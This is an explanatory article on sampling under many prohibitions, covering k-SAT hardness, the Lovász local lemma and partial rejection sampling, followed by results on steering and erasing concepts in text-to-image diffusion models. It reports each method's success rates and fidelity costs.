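Rejection sampling avoids the errors of diffusion samplers because it only tests finished outputs, but it has to throw away every draw that fails. Suppose a list has 100 independent prohibitions. If each removes 1% of outputs, 37% of draws survive, and the sampler needs 2.7 draws on average to produce one acceptable output. If each removes 10%, only one draw in about 37,600 survives, and with 200 such prohibitions the sampler would need an average of 1.4 billion draws.

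Sometimes a sampler can produce exactly the same distribution with far less computation. Suppose a model writes 100 product descriptions independently, and each has a 10% chance of breaking its own prohibition. Rejecting the whole batch whenever one description fails would take about 3.8 million descriptions, while redrawing only the ones that fail would take about 111. This reduction is harder to achieve when prohibitions overlap.

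### Simple prohibitions can combine into a hard problem

Computer scientists study overlapping prohibitions through a problem called k-SAT. An output assigns true or false to each variable, and under the original model each value is an independent fair coin toss. Each prohibition, called a clause, forbids one pattern on k of the variables, so it removes 1 in 2ᵏ of all outputs. The target distribution gives equal probability to every output that contains no forbidden pattern.

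Here is a small formula with four variables, a, b, c and d, and two clauses:

- a and b must not both be true while d is false.
- a, c and d must not all be true.

The two clauses each remove 2 of the 16 outputs, leaving 12. Suppose a program sets the variables in order and makes a, b and c true. It has violated neither clause yet, but neither value of d is allowed. The two clauses together imply a third prohibition, "a, b and c must not all be true", which isn't on the list. Implied prohibitions can combine to produce more, and their number can grow exponentially.

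A computer can still check a finished output easily by testing the clauses one by one. But 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible outputs, and these tests can't be used to choose which to try. When k is 3 or more, finding even one allowed output is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every list could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

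Sampling also requires knowing how many allowed outputs each choice leaves. In the small formula, a is true in 4 of the 12 allowed outputs. An exact sampler that sets a first must therefore make it true with probability 1/3, although the original coin was fair.

Finding one allowed output is enough for avoidance, but fidelity requires sampling, which can be hard even when finding an allowed output is trivial. For example, if certain pairs of people must not appear together on a guest list, an empty list is always allowed. But choosing uniformly among all allowed lists is NP-hard in general when each person is barred from appearing with six others, according to a threshold cited in *Uniform Sampling through the Lovász Local Lemma* (Guo, Jerrum and Liu, 2016).

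### When an allowed output must exist

The Lovász local lemma, which Paul Erdős and László Lovász published in 1975, covers a favourable case. It guarantees an allowed output whenever

e · p · (d + 1) ≤ 1

Here e is the constant (about 2.718), and p is the highest probability that a random draw violates any single prohibition. Each prohibition shares variables with at most d others. The variables must be independent in the original model.

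If each clause covers ten variables, p is 1/1,024. With d = 375, the left-hand side is 2.718 × 376/1,024, or 0.998, so the condition just holds. The formula doesn't include the length of the list, so a million such clauses would still leave an allowed output. Rejection sampling would be impractical, because a random draw would pass a million independent tests of this kind with a probability of about 10⁻⁴²⁴.

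Robin Moser and Gábor Tardos found a fast way to reach an allowed output under essentially the same condition. Their method draws all the variables, then repeatedly picks any violated prohibition and redraws only the variables in it, until no prohibition is violated. But Guo and colleagues point out that the results can be biased.

A row of three lamps illustrates the bias. Each lamp is on or off with equal probability, and neighbouring lamps must not both be on. Five outcomes are allowed, so each should appear 20% of the time. The Moser–Tardos method produces "all off" 22.2% of the time and "both end lamps on" 16.7% of the time. If the first draw has the left and middle lamps on and the right one off, the method redraws only the left and middle lamps. The right lamp stays off, so that run can never end with both end lamps on.

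### Redrawing enough to stay fair

Partial rejection sampling, the method of Guo and colleagues, removes this bias by redrawing a larger region:

1. Draw every variable independently.
2. Collect all violated prohibitions in a set. If there are none, return the output.
3. Examine each prohibition that shares variables with the set. If the current values of the shared variables would still allow a violation, add that prohibition to the set. Otherwise leave it out.
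4. Repeat step 3 for the neighbours of the enlarged set until it stops growing.
5. Redraw every variable in the set and return to step 2.

Suppose that in a row of ten lamps, the first two are on, the third is off, and no other rule is broken. The second lamp is on, so the rule for lamps two and three could still be broken, and the method adds that rule to the set. The third lamp is off, so the rule for lamps three and four is safe whatever the fourth lamp does. The method therefore redraws only the first three lamps and keeps the other seven as they are.

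The method is exact because replacing a run's final output with any other allowed output, while keeping the discarded values, would not change any of the redraws. So each history of redraws can end in any allowed output, and with fair coins all allowed outputs are equally likely.

In the worst case, the set grows to include everything, and the method becomes ordinary rejection sampling. In the best case, no two overlapping prohibitions can be violated at once. The set then never grows, and the simple Moser–Tardos method is already exact. Jerrum (2021), in *Fundamentals of Partial Rejection Sampling*, gives a formula for the average number of redraws in this case:

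P(exactly one prohibition is violated) / P(none is violated)

One of Jerrum's examples has four such clauses on five variables and allows 10 of the 32 outputs. Another 20 outputs violate exactly one clause, so sampling takes an average of 20/10 = 2 redraws. Including the first draw, it uses 9.8 coin tosses on average, compared with 16 for ordinary rejection.

Exact sampling can be slow even in this case. Guo and colleagues construct a chain of clauses in which the first forces one variable to be true, which forces two more to be true, and so on. Only one output satisfies every clause, but at least 3ᵐ outputs violate just the first, where m is the number of links. With 20 links, the list has 80 clauses, and the method needs at least 3.5 billion redraws on average.

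For general lists, Guo and colleagues prove that the expected number of redrawn prohibitions grows only in proportion to the length of the list if

6e · p · d² ≤ 1 and 3e · r · d ≤ 1

The second condition stops the redrawn set from spreading too far. Here r is the highest probability, across pairs of overlapping prohibitions, that the variables they share take values that still allow one of them to be violated. If two clauses share only one variable, r is 1/2 and the condition fails for every d. The proof therefore applies only when overlapping clauses share several variables, and the method can be exponentially slow when they don't.

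### How much overlap sampling can tolerate

The square of d in the first condition is unavoidable, up to a constant. Guo and colleagues show this by turning the guest-list problem into k-SAT. They replace each guest with a block of k/2 variables, which are all false if the guest is invited and not otherwise. For each pair of enemies, a clause forbids the two blocks from both being entirely false. Setting every variable to true always satisfies the formula, but if each variable appears in at least 4 · 2^(k/2) clauses, sampling the solutions even approximately is NP-hard. For k = 20, that threshold is 4,096 clauses per variable, whereas the local lemma guarantees a solution up to about 19,000.

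A result from August 2026 closed most of the gap between what was possible and what was known to be hard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Counting and Sampling Lovász Local Lemma*, proved that counting is efficient if

4e · p · (d + 1)² ≤ 1

and a later version of the paper added an exact sampler under the same condition. The best earlier result for k-SAT required p · d^4.82 to be small. The table compares the new limit with the limit for existence.

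| Variables in each clause | Overlaps allowed for existence | Overlaps allowed for exact sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 375 | 8 |
| 20 | about 386,000 | 309 |

The known hard cases have p · d² a little below 4e², or about 30, while the sampler requires p · (d + 1)² to be at most 0.092. These values differ by a factor of about 320, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies between them.

The square comes from how Liu and colleagues count chains of violated prohibitions. The prohibitions in a chain share no variables, but each is linked to the next through a common neighbour. There are up to d choices for the neighbour and d for the next violated prohibition, so each step has about d² possibilities, each with probability at most p. If p · d² is small enough, long chains are so unlikely that distant prohibitions hardly affect one another.

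The natural approach of setting variables one at a time fails even under this condition. Achlioptas (2026), in *A sampling Lovász Local Lemma*, notes that an unlucky sequence of choices can raise a clause's chance of violation from 1/2ᵏ to 1/2 without a matching reduction in its overlaps with other clauses. A language model also chooses tokens one at a time, so it can face the same problem if it can't predict which beginnings still have allowed endings.

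The 2026 methods instead add whole prohibitions one at a time. They start with a random output and no prohibitions, and maintain a fair sample for the list as it grows. If the current output respects the next prohibition, it is already a fair sample for the longer list. If not, the sampler of Liu and colleagues temporarily removes nearby prohibitions, redraws the local variables, and puts the prohibitions back in a way that restores a fair sample for the old list. Then it tries to add the new prohibition again. Removing prohibitions never increases p or d, so the guarantee holds throughout. In Achlioptas's version, a random walk changes the output after each addition, and stopping at the first allowed output could introduce bias.

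The exact sampler's expected number of tests grows only in proportion to the length of the list, so exact sampling stays practical for lists of any length if overlaps remain below the limit.

Real lists mix common and rare violations, and using a single value of p means treating every violation as if it were as likely as the most common one. *A general counting and sampling Lovász local lemma* (Jain, Mizgerd and Pham, 2026) gives each prohibition its own condition, which depends on how likely it is to be violated and on the prohibitions up to two steps away. The method also handles biased coins and other unequal probabilities. It is approximate, but users can make the error as small as they like, and the running time is polynomial in the problem size and the accuracy.

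These limits apply to the worst possible lists, and random lists can be much longer. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that almost uniform sampling is efficient for nearly all random formulas with up to 2ᵏ/k¹⁶ clauses per variable, where k is the number of variables in each clause. The worst-case limit is closer to 2^(k/2), and solutions stop existing at about 0.69 · 2ᵏ. He and colleagues report that Chen, Lonkar and colleagues reached similar densities in 2025, but with a running time whose exponent grew with k and the density. The new theorem applies only when k is more than a million, so for now it is more a result about what is possible in principle than about practical lists.

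### What carries over to neural generators

The local lemma assumes independent variables and prohibitions that each depend on only a few of them. Pixels and words are not independent, and "no people" depends on the whole picture. The random numbers that drive the generator could serve as the independent variables, but then almost every prohibition would depend on almost all of them. Each prohibition would overlap with every other, so d + 1 would equal the length of the list.

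For 20 prohibitions, the condition of Liu and colleagues would then require each to remove at most 0.023% of outputs. Together they would remove less than 0.5%, so ordinary rejection sampling would succeed on the first draw more than 99.5% of the time. The theorem is correct in this case but saves almost nothing compared with rejection sampling.

Redrawing part of an output is also harder with a neural generator. The lamps are independent, so a sampler can toss three coins again and leave the rest unchanged. Redrawing the middle of a story exactly requires the distribution of the middle given both the beginning and the ending, but a language model gives only the distribution of the next token given the earlier ones.

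Exact sampling is therefore easy when violations are rare, prohibitions are local and few of them overlap. The product descriptions are the simplest example, with d = 0. Records in a synthetic database could also qualify if the model generates them separately and each rule compares only a few of them.

Outside this regime, NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast for every list, but a particular list may still be easy. For example, rejection sampling easily handles a list of twenty synonyms if the concept is rare. Lists of interlocking requirements, such as the rules for a timetable, are more likely to resemble the hard formulas.

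### Easy to sample, but hard for diffusion

A diffusion model may be unable to sample a distribution even when other methods can do so easily. Montanari and Vu (2026) demonstrate this in *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions* with an example that involves no prohibitions. Each output starts as a list of n numbers, with 1/√k or −1/√k in each of k randomly chosen positions and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying every entry by every other entry, and by itself, gives the output, an n × n matrix. A few lines of code can sample this distribution exactly.

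A diffusion model has to recover such matrices from noise. At time t, its noisy state is

y = t · x + noise of variance t

where x is the finished matrix, so the signal becomes clearer as t increases. When k is much larger than √n but much smaller than n, a denoiser with unlimited computing time could recover the matrix from about t = 2k · ln(n/k). According to a widely accepted conjecture, no polynomial-time denoiser can do noticeably better than guessing zero until about t = n/2.

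That gap can ruin the samples. During training, the noisy state contains a real matrix, which becomes detectable once t passes n/2, but during generation the sampler has to create the matrix itself. The denoiser outputs almost zero in the early steps, so no pattern forms. When t passes n/2, the denoiser correctly detects only noise and keeps outputting zero.

Montanari and Vu prove that each efficient denoiser in a broad class has an efficient counterpart with almost the same training error whose samples are completely wrong. The difference in error shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, so minimising the error hardly favours one over the other. They also prove that every near-optimal efficient denoiser fails if its output changes smoothly enough with its input and stays close to zero on pure noise. A less smooth denoiser might still succeed, but minimising the usual training error would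 be a poor way to find it.

They tested the prediction with n = 350 and k = 20. Half of the target outputs were matrices of this kind, with norm 1, and half were all zeros. A trained graph neural network denoised well when t was above the threshold of 175 but could not overcome the barrier below it. The matrices it generated had norms close to 0, so the half with norm 1 was effectively missing. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, was at least 0.48. The theory predicts 0.50 for large n.

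Solutions to random lists of constraints may have the same problem. Montanari and Vu give them as another example but say that applying their theorem would take more technical work. For the matrices, a simple workaround is to have a diffusion model generate the original list of n numbers and then use ordinary code to multiply them. This requires knowing the hidden structure, which can be hard to identify from data.

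## What happens when image models are steered away from several concepts at once?

Text-to-image models can produce sexual, violent and hateful pictures, and developers usually want to prevent all of these at once. One approach is to put every unwanted category on one list and steer the model away from the whole list. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared such a list with shorter ones. In every comparison, steering away from the full list was less effective at blocking harmful images than steering away from only the category that matched the user's request.

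### Safe Latent Diffusion

Most of the tests used Safe Latent Diffusion, a form of negative guidance that Patrick Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2023. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image three times, once without a prompt, once with the user's prompt, and once with a list of harmful keywords. The sampler then moves the image towards the user's prompt and away from the keywords. As *VSF* describes, how strongly it pushes each pixel away from the keywords depends on how much the predictions for the prompt and the keywords differ.

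The standard list has twenty keywords in seven categories, including "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "theft". The software joins the keywords into one prompt, so the sampler calculates a single direction for the whole list.

Xiang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a safety test originally made for video generators. They checked the images from the sexual prompts with a nudity detector and those from the violent prompts with a broader classifier of inappropriate images.

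| Keywords | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

When image models were steered away from the full list of keywords, which includes "sexual" and "nudity", almost half of the images from sexual prompts were still harmful. The share was 3.2% when the sexual keywords were used alone.

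The rise from 67.2% to 72.4% under the hate keywords could be chance. It amounts to 26 more images out of 500, and if the two sets of images were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 percentage points. The table gives strong evidence that steering away from the wrong category fails to prevent nudity, but only weak evidence that it increases it.

Combining categories didn't always weaken the effect of steering. On violent prompts, steering away from both hate and sexual content left 20.4% of images harmful, a smaller share than steering away from either one alone.

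### Other keywords and other models

Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with a list of seven category names and with a list of 42 more specific terms to check whether the result depended on the wording. They also tried Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, and SAFREE, a method that edits the prompt instead of the noise prediction. SAFREE represents the prompt as vectors and, where it detects harmful meaning, removes the part that lies in the same subspace as the harmful keywords. The table shows the share of images generated from sexual prompts that were harmful.

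| Setting | Unguided | Sexual content only | Hate and sexual content | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 keywords | 67.2% | 3.2% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 7 keywords | 67.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 42.9% |
| 42 keywords | 67.2% | 2.8% | 28.2% | 25.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| SAFREE | 67.2% | 32.6% | 41.0% | 63.0% |

The full list did worse than the matching category in every row, but by widely varying amounts. With 42 keywords, two categories left about as many harmful images as seven, so the number of categories doesn't explain the loss by itself. On Stable Diffusion 3, the full list removed almost two thirds of the harmful images, while SAFREE with the full list removed hardly any.

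The rate rose less consistently under the hate keywords. It rose by 5.5 points with seven keywords, 5.4 with SAFREE and 0.2 with 42 keywords, but fell by 0.8 points on Stable Diffusion 3.

### Do the directions cancel out?

Xiang and colleagues attribute the losses to two kinds of "harmful conflicts" between categories. In directional inconsistency, the directions for different categories differ, so pushing an image away from hate may have no effect on nudity or may even move the image towards it. In directional attenuation, the directions partly cancel when combined, which weakens the push against each category.

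For the first, they calculated a direction for each category and plotted the directions in three dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA). Some directions overlapped, others were opposed, and the pattern changed from step to step. These plots need some caution because standard PCA first subtracts the average direction. The resulting directions add up to zero, so some must point against others even if the original directions were similar.

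For the second, they measured how much of each category's direction the combined direction retained, using a "retention ratio" that equals the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine was low for the sexual direction on sexual prompts and fluctuated during sampling.

The sum of several directions can have a low cosine with each of them even when nothing has cancelled. For example, the sum of seven perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of only 0.38 with each, although it contains them all at full strength. Suppose the push against sexual content has a strength of 1. Adding six perpendicular pushes leaves it at 1, while averaging all seven reduces it to 0.14. If each of the other six has a component of −0.1 along the sexual direction, the sum still has a strength of 0.4 in that direction. Whether listing more concepts weakens the push against each one therefore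 depends on how the software combines the pushes.

### Joined keywords and separate scores

The formulas for negative guidance subtract one score difference for each forbidden concept. Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts a single difference, for a prompt that names all the concepts. The poor results for the full list are therefore evidence against joining keywords in one prompt. They don't show what would happen if the sampler calculated seven differences separately and added them.

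Joining the concepts in one prompt also changes the meaning, because a prompt that lists hate, violence and nudity describes a picture with all three. Steering away from that picture is closer to avoiding the combination than to avoiding each concept, and a nude portrait without hate or violence already avoids the combination. This probably explains part of the loss, although a text encoder may not treat a list of keywords as a strict AND.

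The effect of wording supports this reading. On a larger set of 3,443 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, 25.2% of images were still harmful with the standard joined list. Using the same method but replacing the keywords with synonyms reduced this to 14.8%. A more detailed list gave 19.1%, and a more abstract one gave 26.9%.

Cancellation also does not easily explain SAFREE's failure. If the subspace for the full list contains the subspace for sexual content, projecting out the full subspace removes at least everything that the sexual keywords alone would remove. The failure then more likely comes from how SAFREE encodes the longer list or how it decides which parts of the prompt need editing.

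Summed scores have problems of their own, but the experiments with joined keywords don't measure them.

### Steering along one category at a time

As a remedy, Xiang and colleagues propose Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), which keeps the harmful categories separate and selects one afresh at each sampling step. The sampler computes a direction for the user's prompt and for each category, all relative to the prediction without a prompt. It picks the category whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with the user's direction, then applies Safe Latent Diffusion with only that category's keywords.

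CASG was tested on four sets of harmful prompts. An image counted as harmful if either the nudity detector or the broader classifier flagged it.

| Prompt set | Unguided | Joined list | Dominant category only |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 42.2% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 58.3% | 25.2% | 9.8% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3% | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| CoProv2 | 28.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

CASG improved avoidance without worsening FID (lower is better) on 1,000 harmless captions. FID was 52.1 with the joined list and 52.0 with CASG. Combining the same idea with SAFREE brought smaller gains. On T2VSafetyBench, the rate fell from 41.5% to 37.5%, while FID rose from 43.8 to 46.3.

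Choosing the category once, before sampling, was less reliable. When GPT-4o classified each prompt and the sampler used the matching keywords throughout, the rate on T2VSafetyBench was 12.3%, close to CASG's. On Unsafe Diffusion it was 20.1%, worse than with the joined list. Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4o misclassifying ambiguous prompts and partly to keeping the category fixed. Updating the category during sampling is slower because every category needs its own prediction. With seven categories, an image took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.0.

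CASG sacrifices more on prompts that call for two kinds of harm, such as a violent sexual scene, because it pushes against only one of them at each step. It may alternate between them, but nothing ensures that the weaker one gets enough correction. The exact rule for conditionally independent concepts would push against both at every step. Xiang and colleagues report no separate results for prompts that combine two harms.

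The CASG paper acknowledges that when a request is harmful, CASG can change more of the image than the harmful content, and it describes this as acceptable because providers put safety first. None of these measurements tests whether the allowed images for a harmful prompt still appear in their original proportions to one another.

### When the push begins

The timing of negative guidance also affects whether the unwanted object disappears. According to the summary in *VSF*, Ban and colleagues found in 2024 that a negative prompt acts with a delay, cancelling the unwanted object only after the model has begun to form it. Guidance that acts too early can induce the object instead, which they called reverse activation. They suggested starting the guidance later and found that this worked.

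Starting late is also risky, because the early steps fix the layout of a picture. Several newer methods therefore let the image take shape briefly before they fully enforce a prohibition. *NEGATE* (Kang and Lin, 2026) does this for Mochi, a text-to-video model. The method measures how far the guidance from the user's prompt points towards the forbidden concept, and corrects that guidance only if this exceeds a limit, which starts loose and tightens to zero by the end of sampling.

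A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then judged how often the videos broke a prohibition.

| Method | Videos that broke a prohibition |
|---|---|
| Mochi without correction | 36.25% |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 41.75% |
| NEGATE with a fixed limit | 30.25% |
| NEGATE with a tightening limit | 23.00% |

The fixed limit also disrupted the early structure of the videos, for example by putting light sources in unnatural places.

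The negative prompt did worse than no correction, but the test covers eight kinds of negation, not just a list of forbidden objects. These include double negatives such as "a stage that is not unlit" and requests like "a person holding a phone but not using it". A negative prompt is a poor tool for some of these, so reverse activation alone can't explain the worse result.

### Correcting only what exceeds a threshold

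Concept Removal Guidance, the method of Choi and colleagues, also leaves an image alone until there is evidence of the forbidden concept. The evidence comes from comparing the network's noise predictions:

‖ε(prompt) − ε‖² − ‖ε(prompt) − ε(concept)‖²

Here ε is the prediction without a prompt, and the other two terms are the predictions for the user's prompt and the forbidden concept. The result is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the concept's prediction than to ε. The method adds up these results over the earlier steps and includes an estimate for the finished image. The total, P, is the concept's presence score.

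If P is above a threshold τ, the sampler subtracts the following multiple of the concept's direction, ε(concept) − ε:

(P − τ) / (k · ‖ε(concept) − ε‖²)

The setting k controls how much weight the estimate for the finished image gets. In practice, Choi and colleagues apply about 1.8 times the smallest change that would bring the score back to the threshold, which removes the concept more reliably.

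The correction grows in proportion to the excess over the threshold, which avoids the steep odds term in Dynamic Negative Guidance that Choi and colleagues found hard to tune for text prompts. They used their own version of that method to try to remove nudity from images made with P4D, a set of prompts designed to bypass safety measures. At a low sensitivity setting, 51.7% of the images still contained nudity, and multiplying the guidance by ten raised this to 64.2%. A higher sensitivity lowered the rate to 22.5% but left some harmless images blurred or oversaturated. Capping the guidance reduced the damage, but the lowest cap they tried let more nudity through on all three sets of adversarial prompts.

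Concept Removal Guidance left nudity in 2.6% of the P4D images, compared with 33.8% for an ordinary negative prompt and 78.8% for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. Choi and colleagues also used FID to compare the guided images for 1,000 ordinary captions with those from the original model. FID measures fidelity more directly here than usual, because nearly all of these images should stay the same. It was 36.1 for their method and 51.7 for the negative prompt. Lowering the threshold from 45 to 0 raised FID from 31.2 to 52.1.

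Another test removed Van Gogh's style and checked whether four other artists' styles were preserved. People recognised Van Gogh in 83.7% of the relevant images before the removal and 25.9% after it, while their accuracy on the other four artists went from 80.3% to 82.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy on those four fell from 90% to 78% on the same task, so how well the other styles appear to be preserved depends on the judge.

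### Two separate prohibitions

Choi and colleagues also removed violence and nudity together, using a separate direction and presence score for each. The sampler corrects for one concept, then the other. The rates below are averages over three sets of adversarial prompts for each concept.

| Forbidden | Violent images | Nude images | FID against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6% | 81.9% | – |
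| Violence | 27.6% | 78.8% | 37.6 |
| Nudity | 88.9% | 8.3% | 36.1 |
| Both | 24.1% | 10.7% | 43.2 |

Both prohibitions still worked when combined on a real image model. Forbidding both was slightly better against violence than forbidding violence alone, and slightly worse against nudity than forbidding nudity alone. Image fidelity fell, with FID on ordinary captions rising from about 37 to 43. But with joined keywords and Safe Latent Diffusion, the full list protected far less well against nudity than the sexual keywords alone. The methods, prompts and list lengths differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using separate directions.

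Correcting for one concept after another can still fail if the directions conflict. Suppose a method must make the guidance (1, 1) have no positive component along either of two unwanted directions, a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.6, 0.8). Correcting for a gives (0, 1), and then correcting for b gives (0.48, 0.36), which has a positive component along a again. In the opposite order, the result has no positive component along a but still has one along b. Solving for both conditions at once lets a sampler find the smallest change that satisfies them, which gives (0, 0). With twenty prohibitions, there are 190 pairs that could conflict. Kang and Lin also correct for several negations in turn, so the same problem could arise with their method.

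### Protecting what the user asked for

Forbidden concepts often overlap with the request. A picture of a bathroom without a bathtub should still have tiles and taps, but the direction for "bathtub" probably includes some of those features too. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) removes the overlap before subtracting the direction.

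Their method works inside the network, on its attention features. In attention, each patch of the image weighs the words of the prompt by how well they match it, then collects information from them in proportion. The method calculates these features for the user's prompt, z⁺, and for the negative prompt, z⁻. It then splits z⁻ into a part parallel to z⁺ and a part perpendicular to it, and subtracts only the perpendicular part:

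new z⁺ = z⁺ − α · (z⁻ − projection of z⁻ onto z⁺)

With z⁺ = (3, 0), z⁻ = (2, 1) and α = 2, plain subtraction gives (−1, −2), which reverses the requested feature. Subtracting only the part of z⁻ orthogonal to z⁺ gives (3, −2), which keeps the feature. But anything the forbidden concept shares with the request then stays in the picture.

Ko and colleagues built a test of 200 cases in which the image model FLUX often adds something nobody asked for, such as the bathtub. Without the orthogonal step, images became noisy and stopped matching the prompt before the unwanted object disappeared. In a study, 111 participants chose the images that matched the prompt and lacked the unwanted object. The orthogonal method scored 70.81%, compared with 52.03% for an image editor that removed the object afterwards and 36.44% for an ordinary negative prompt.

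Ko and colleagues steer a model away from several concepts by listing them all in one negative prompt, as Safe Latent Diffusion does. In one example, forbidding "stethoscope" and "man" together produced an image of a woman without a stethoscope. They show only sample images, without success rates, so it isn't known how quickly the method weakens as the list grows.

### Flipping the sign

*VSF* introduced Value Sign Flip for models that produce an image in one to eight steps. Ordinary negative guidance works badly on these models. In one four-step example, a winter landscape with "lake" as the negative prompt still contained a lake, and the trees were heavily oversaturated.

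Value Sign Flip adds the negative prompt's words to the user's prompt but reverses the sign of the information they contribute. When a patch of the image starts to look like an umbrella, it gives more weight to the forbidden word "umbrella", and the reversed contribution cancels the emerging umbrella. The correction therefore adapts to each part of the image and each sampling step.

The test used 200 difficult prompts, many of which asked for an object without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels.

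| Method | Forbidden element absent | Requested object present | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28 steps | 30.0% | 100% | 0.956 |
| Value Sign Flip, quality setting | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
| Value Sign Flip, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |

Even the strong setting left the forbidden element in almost half the images, and it also omitted the requested object more often. Partial cancellation can also distort an object. When "car" appeared in both the request and the negative prompt, the model drew a half-cancelled, abstract car.

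A long list of forbidden words could weaken this method because all the words share a fixed total of attention. Suppose an image patch gives a weight of 1 to each of ten requested words and a weight of 10 to a forbidden word it resembles. The request and the prohibition then get half the attention each. Adding twenty unrelated forbidden words, each with a weight of 1, cuts each share to a quarter, and the unrelated words get the other half. Real attention weights may be more selective, which would reduce the dilution.

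### A list that grows during sampling

*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) uses long negative prompts to generate unfamiliar objects. For a "new type of pet", a vision-language model identifies the animal in the estimated clean image at each step. The software adds that animal's name to the negative prompt, so an image that first resembles a cat and then a rabbit is steered away from both.

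They compared this with fixed lists that GPT-4o wrote in advance, such as the ten most common kinds of pet. The scores are averages over pets, plants, garments and vehicles. Novelty measures how unfamiliar the objects are, and validity measures how often they still belong to the requested category.

| Negative prompt | Novelty | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.065 | 1.000 |
| Fixed list of 10 | 0.093 | 0.867 |
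| Fixed list of 15 | 0.108 | 0.805 |
| Fixed list of 28 | 0.100 | 0.828 |
| Accumulated during sampling | 0.401 | 0.917 |

Nearly tripling the length of the fixed list barely changed novelty, and every fixed list made more objects unrecognisable as members of their category. The accumulated row uses the most successful of four vision-language models, and novelty was 0.158 with the weakest.

Novelty fell to 0.060 when each step used only the latest answer and not the earlier ones, because the image could drift back towards an animal it had already moved away from. Novelty was also low, at 0.065, when a list of answers accumulated for one image was used on another.

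The results also depended on when each forbidden word took effect. Golan and colleagues took the final list of forbidden words for an image and generated the image again from the same noise, with the whole list active from the first step. In the examples they show, the new images were more conventional. A bag with an unusual shape and flower ornaments, for instance, became an ordinary plastic bag.

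About 87% of the accumulated method's pets belonged to no known kind. This is an advantage for creative work, but it would be a severe loss of fidelity for someone who only wanted to exclude cats and dogs, because the target distribution for that request would still contain rabbits, parrots and goldfish in their original proportions.

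## What else is lost when many concepts are erased from a model's weights?

Anyone who runs their own copy of a model can switch off negative guidance, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Concept erasure changes the weights, so the prohibition stays in every copy. But all prompts share those weights, so an edit aimed at one concept can spoil pictures of another. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a leading method to erase twenty objects and twenty celebrities from a model. A classifier then failed to recognise about 41% of the model's pictures of other objects, up from about 3% before the erasure.

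### Training the subtraction into the model

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced an early method, Erased Stable Diffusion, in 2023. It trains one copy of the model and keeps another fixed. When the prompt is the forbidden concept c, the trained copy learns to reproduce the score

s(x) − η · (s_c(x) − s(x))

This is ordinary negative guidance with scale η, computed from the fixed copy's scores. A perfectly trained copy therefore follows the inverse-power formula for this prompt and has that formula's faults.

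The formula covers only prompts that name the concept. If a user forbids horses, the target distribution for "a farm" consists of the original farm pictures that don't show horses. For "a horse", almost every original picture is forbidden, so hardly any target remains and the method has to substitute something else. Fidelity therefore depends mostly on prompts the formula doesn't cover.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes this kind of erasure as tied to the prompts used in training, so different wording can bring the concept back. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, give the example of a model with "horse" erased that still drew horses when the prompt mentioned a jockey but no horse.

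Many later methods also train the model to preserve other concepts. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) sets out a general objective in which one term moves the prediction for the erased concept towards that of a neutral concept, and another keeps the predictions for some unrelated concepts unchanged. The objective directly protects only the concepts included in that second term.

### Merging many erasures into one set of weights

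MACE, which Shilin Lu and colleagues published in 2024, can erase many concepts. For each concept, it trains a separate pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix in the network's attention layers. A mask marks where the concept appears in each training image, and training weakens the link between the concept's name and that part of the image.

MACE looks for a single new matrix whose output matches, as closely as possible, that of the model with a concept's add-on for each erased concept's words, and that of the original model for a sample of general words. Summing the add-ons would instead apply all of them to every prompt.

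These goals can conflict because the matrix is linear. Fixing its outputs for "macaw" and "cup" also fixes its output for any mixture of those two word vectors. If the vector for "parrot" is close to such a mixture, the output for "parrot" changes too, even though neither goal involves parrots.

### From ten objects to twenty

Tu and colleagues used MACE to erase concept lists of different lengths from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured the damage by domain-specific accuracy, calculated separately for objects and celebrities. This is the share of pictures of retained concepts that a classifier recognises correctly. For objects, they kept 100 categories and generated eight pictures of each. They also computed FID for 10,000 ordinary captions.

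| Erased concepts | Erased objects still recognised, MACE | Retained objects recognised, MACE | FID, MACE | Retained objects recognised, hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 5.0% | 92.87% | 18.37 | 93.38% |
| 10 objects, 10 celebrities | 8.8% | 81.25% | 18.51 | 87.00% |
| 20 objects | 7.2% | 79.87% | 18.75 | 82.50% |
| 20 objects, 20 celebrities | 5.3% | 59.12% | 18.05 | 73.88% |
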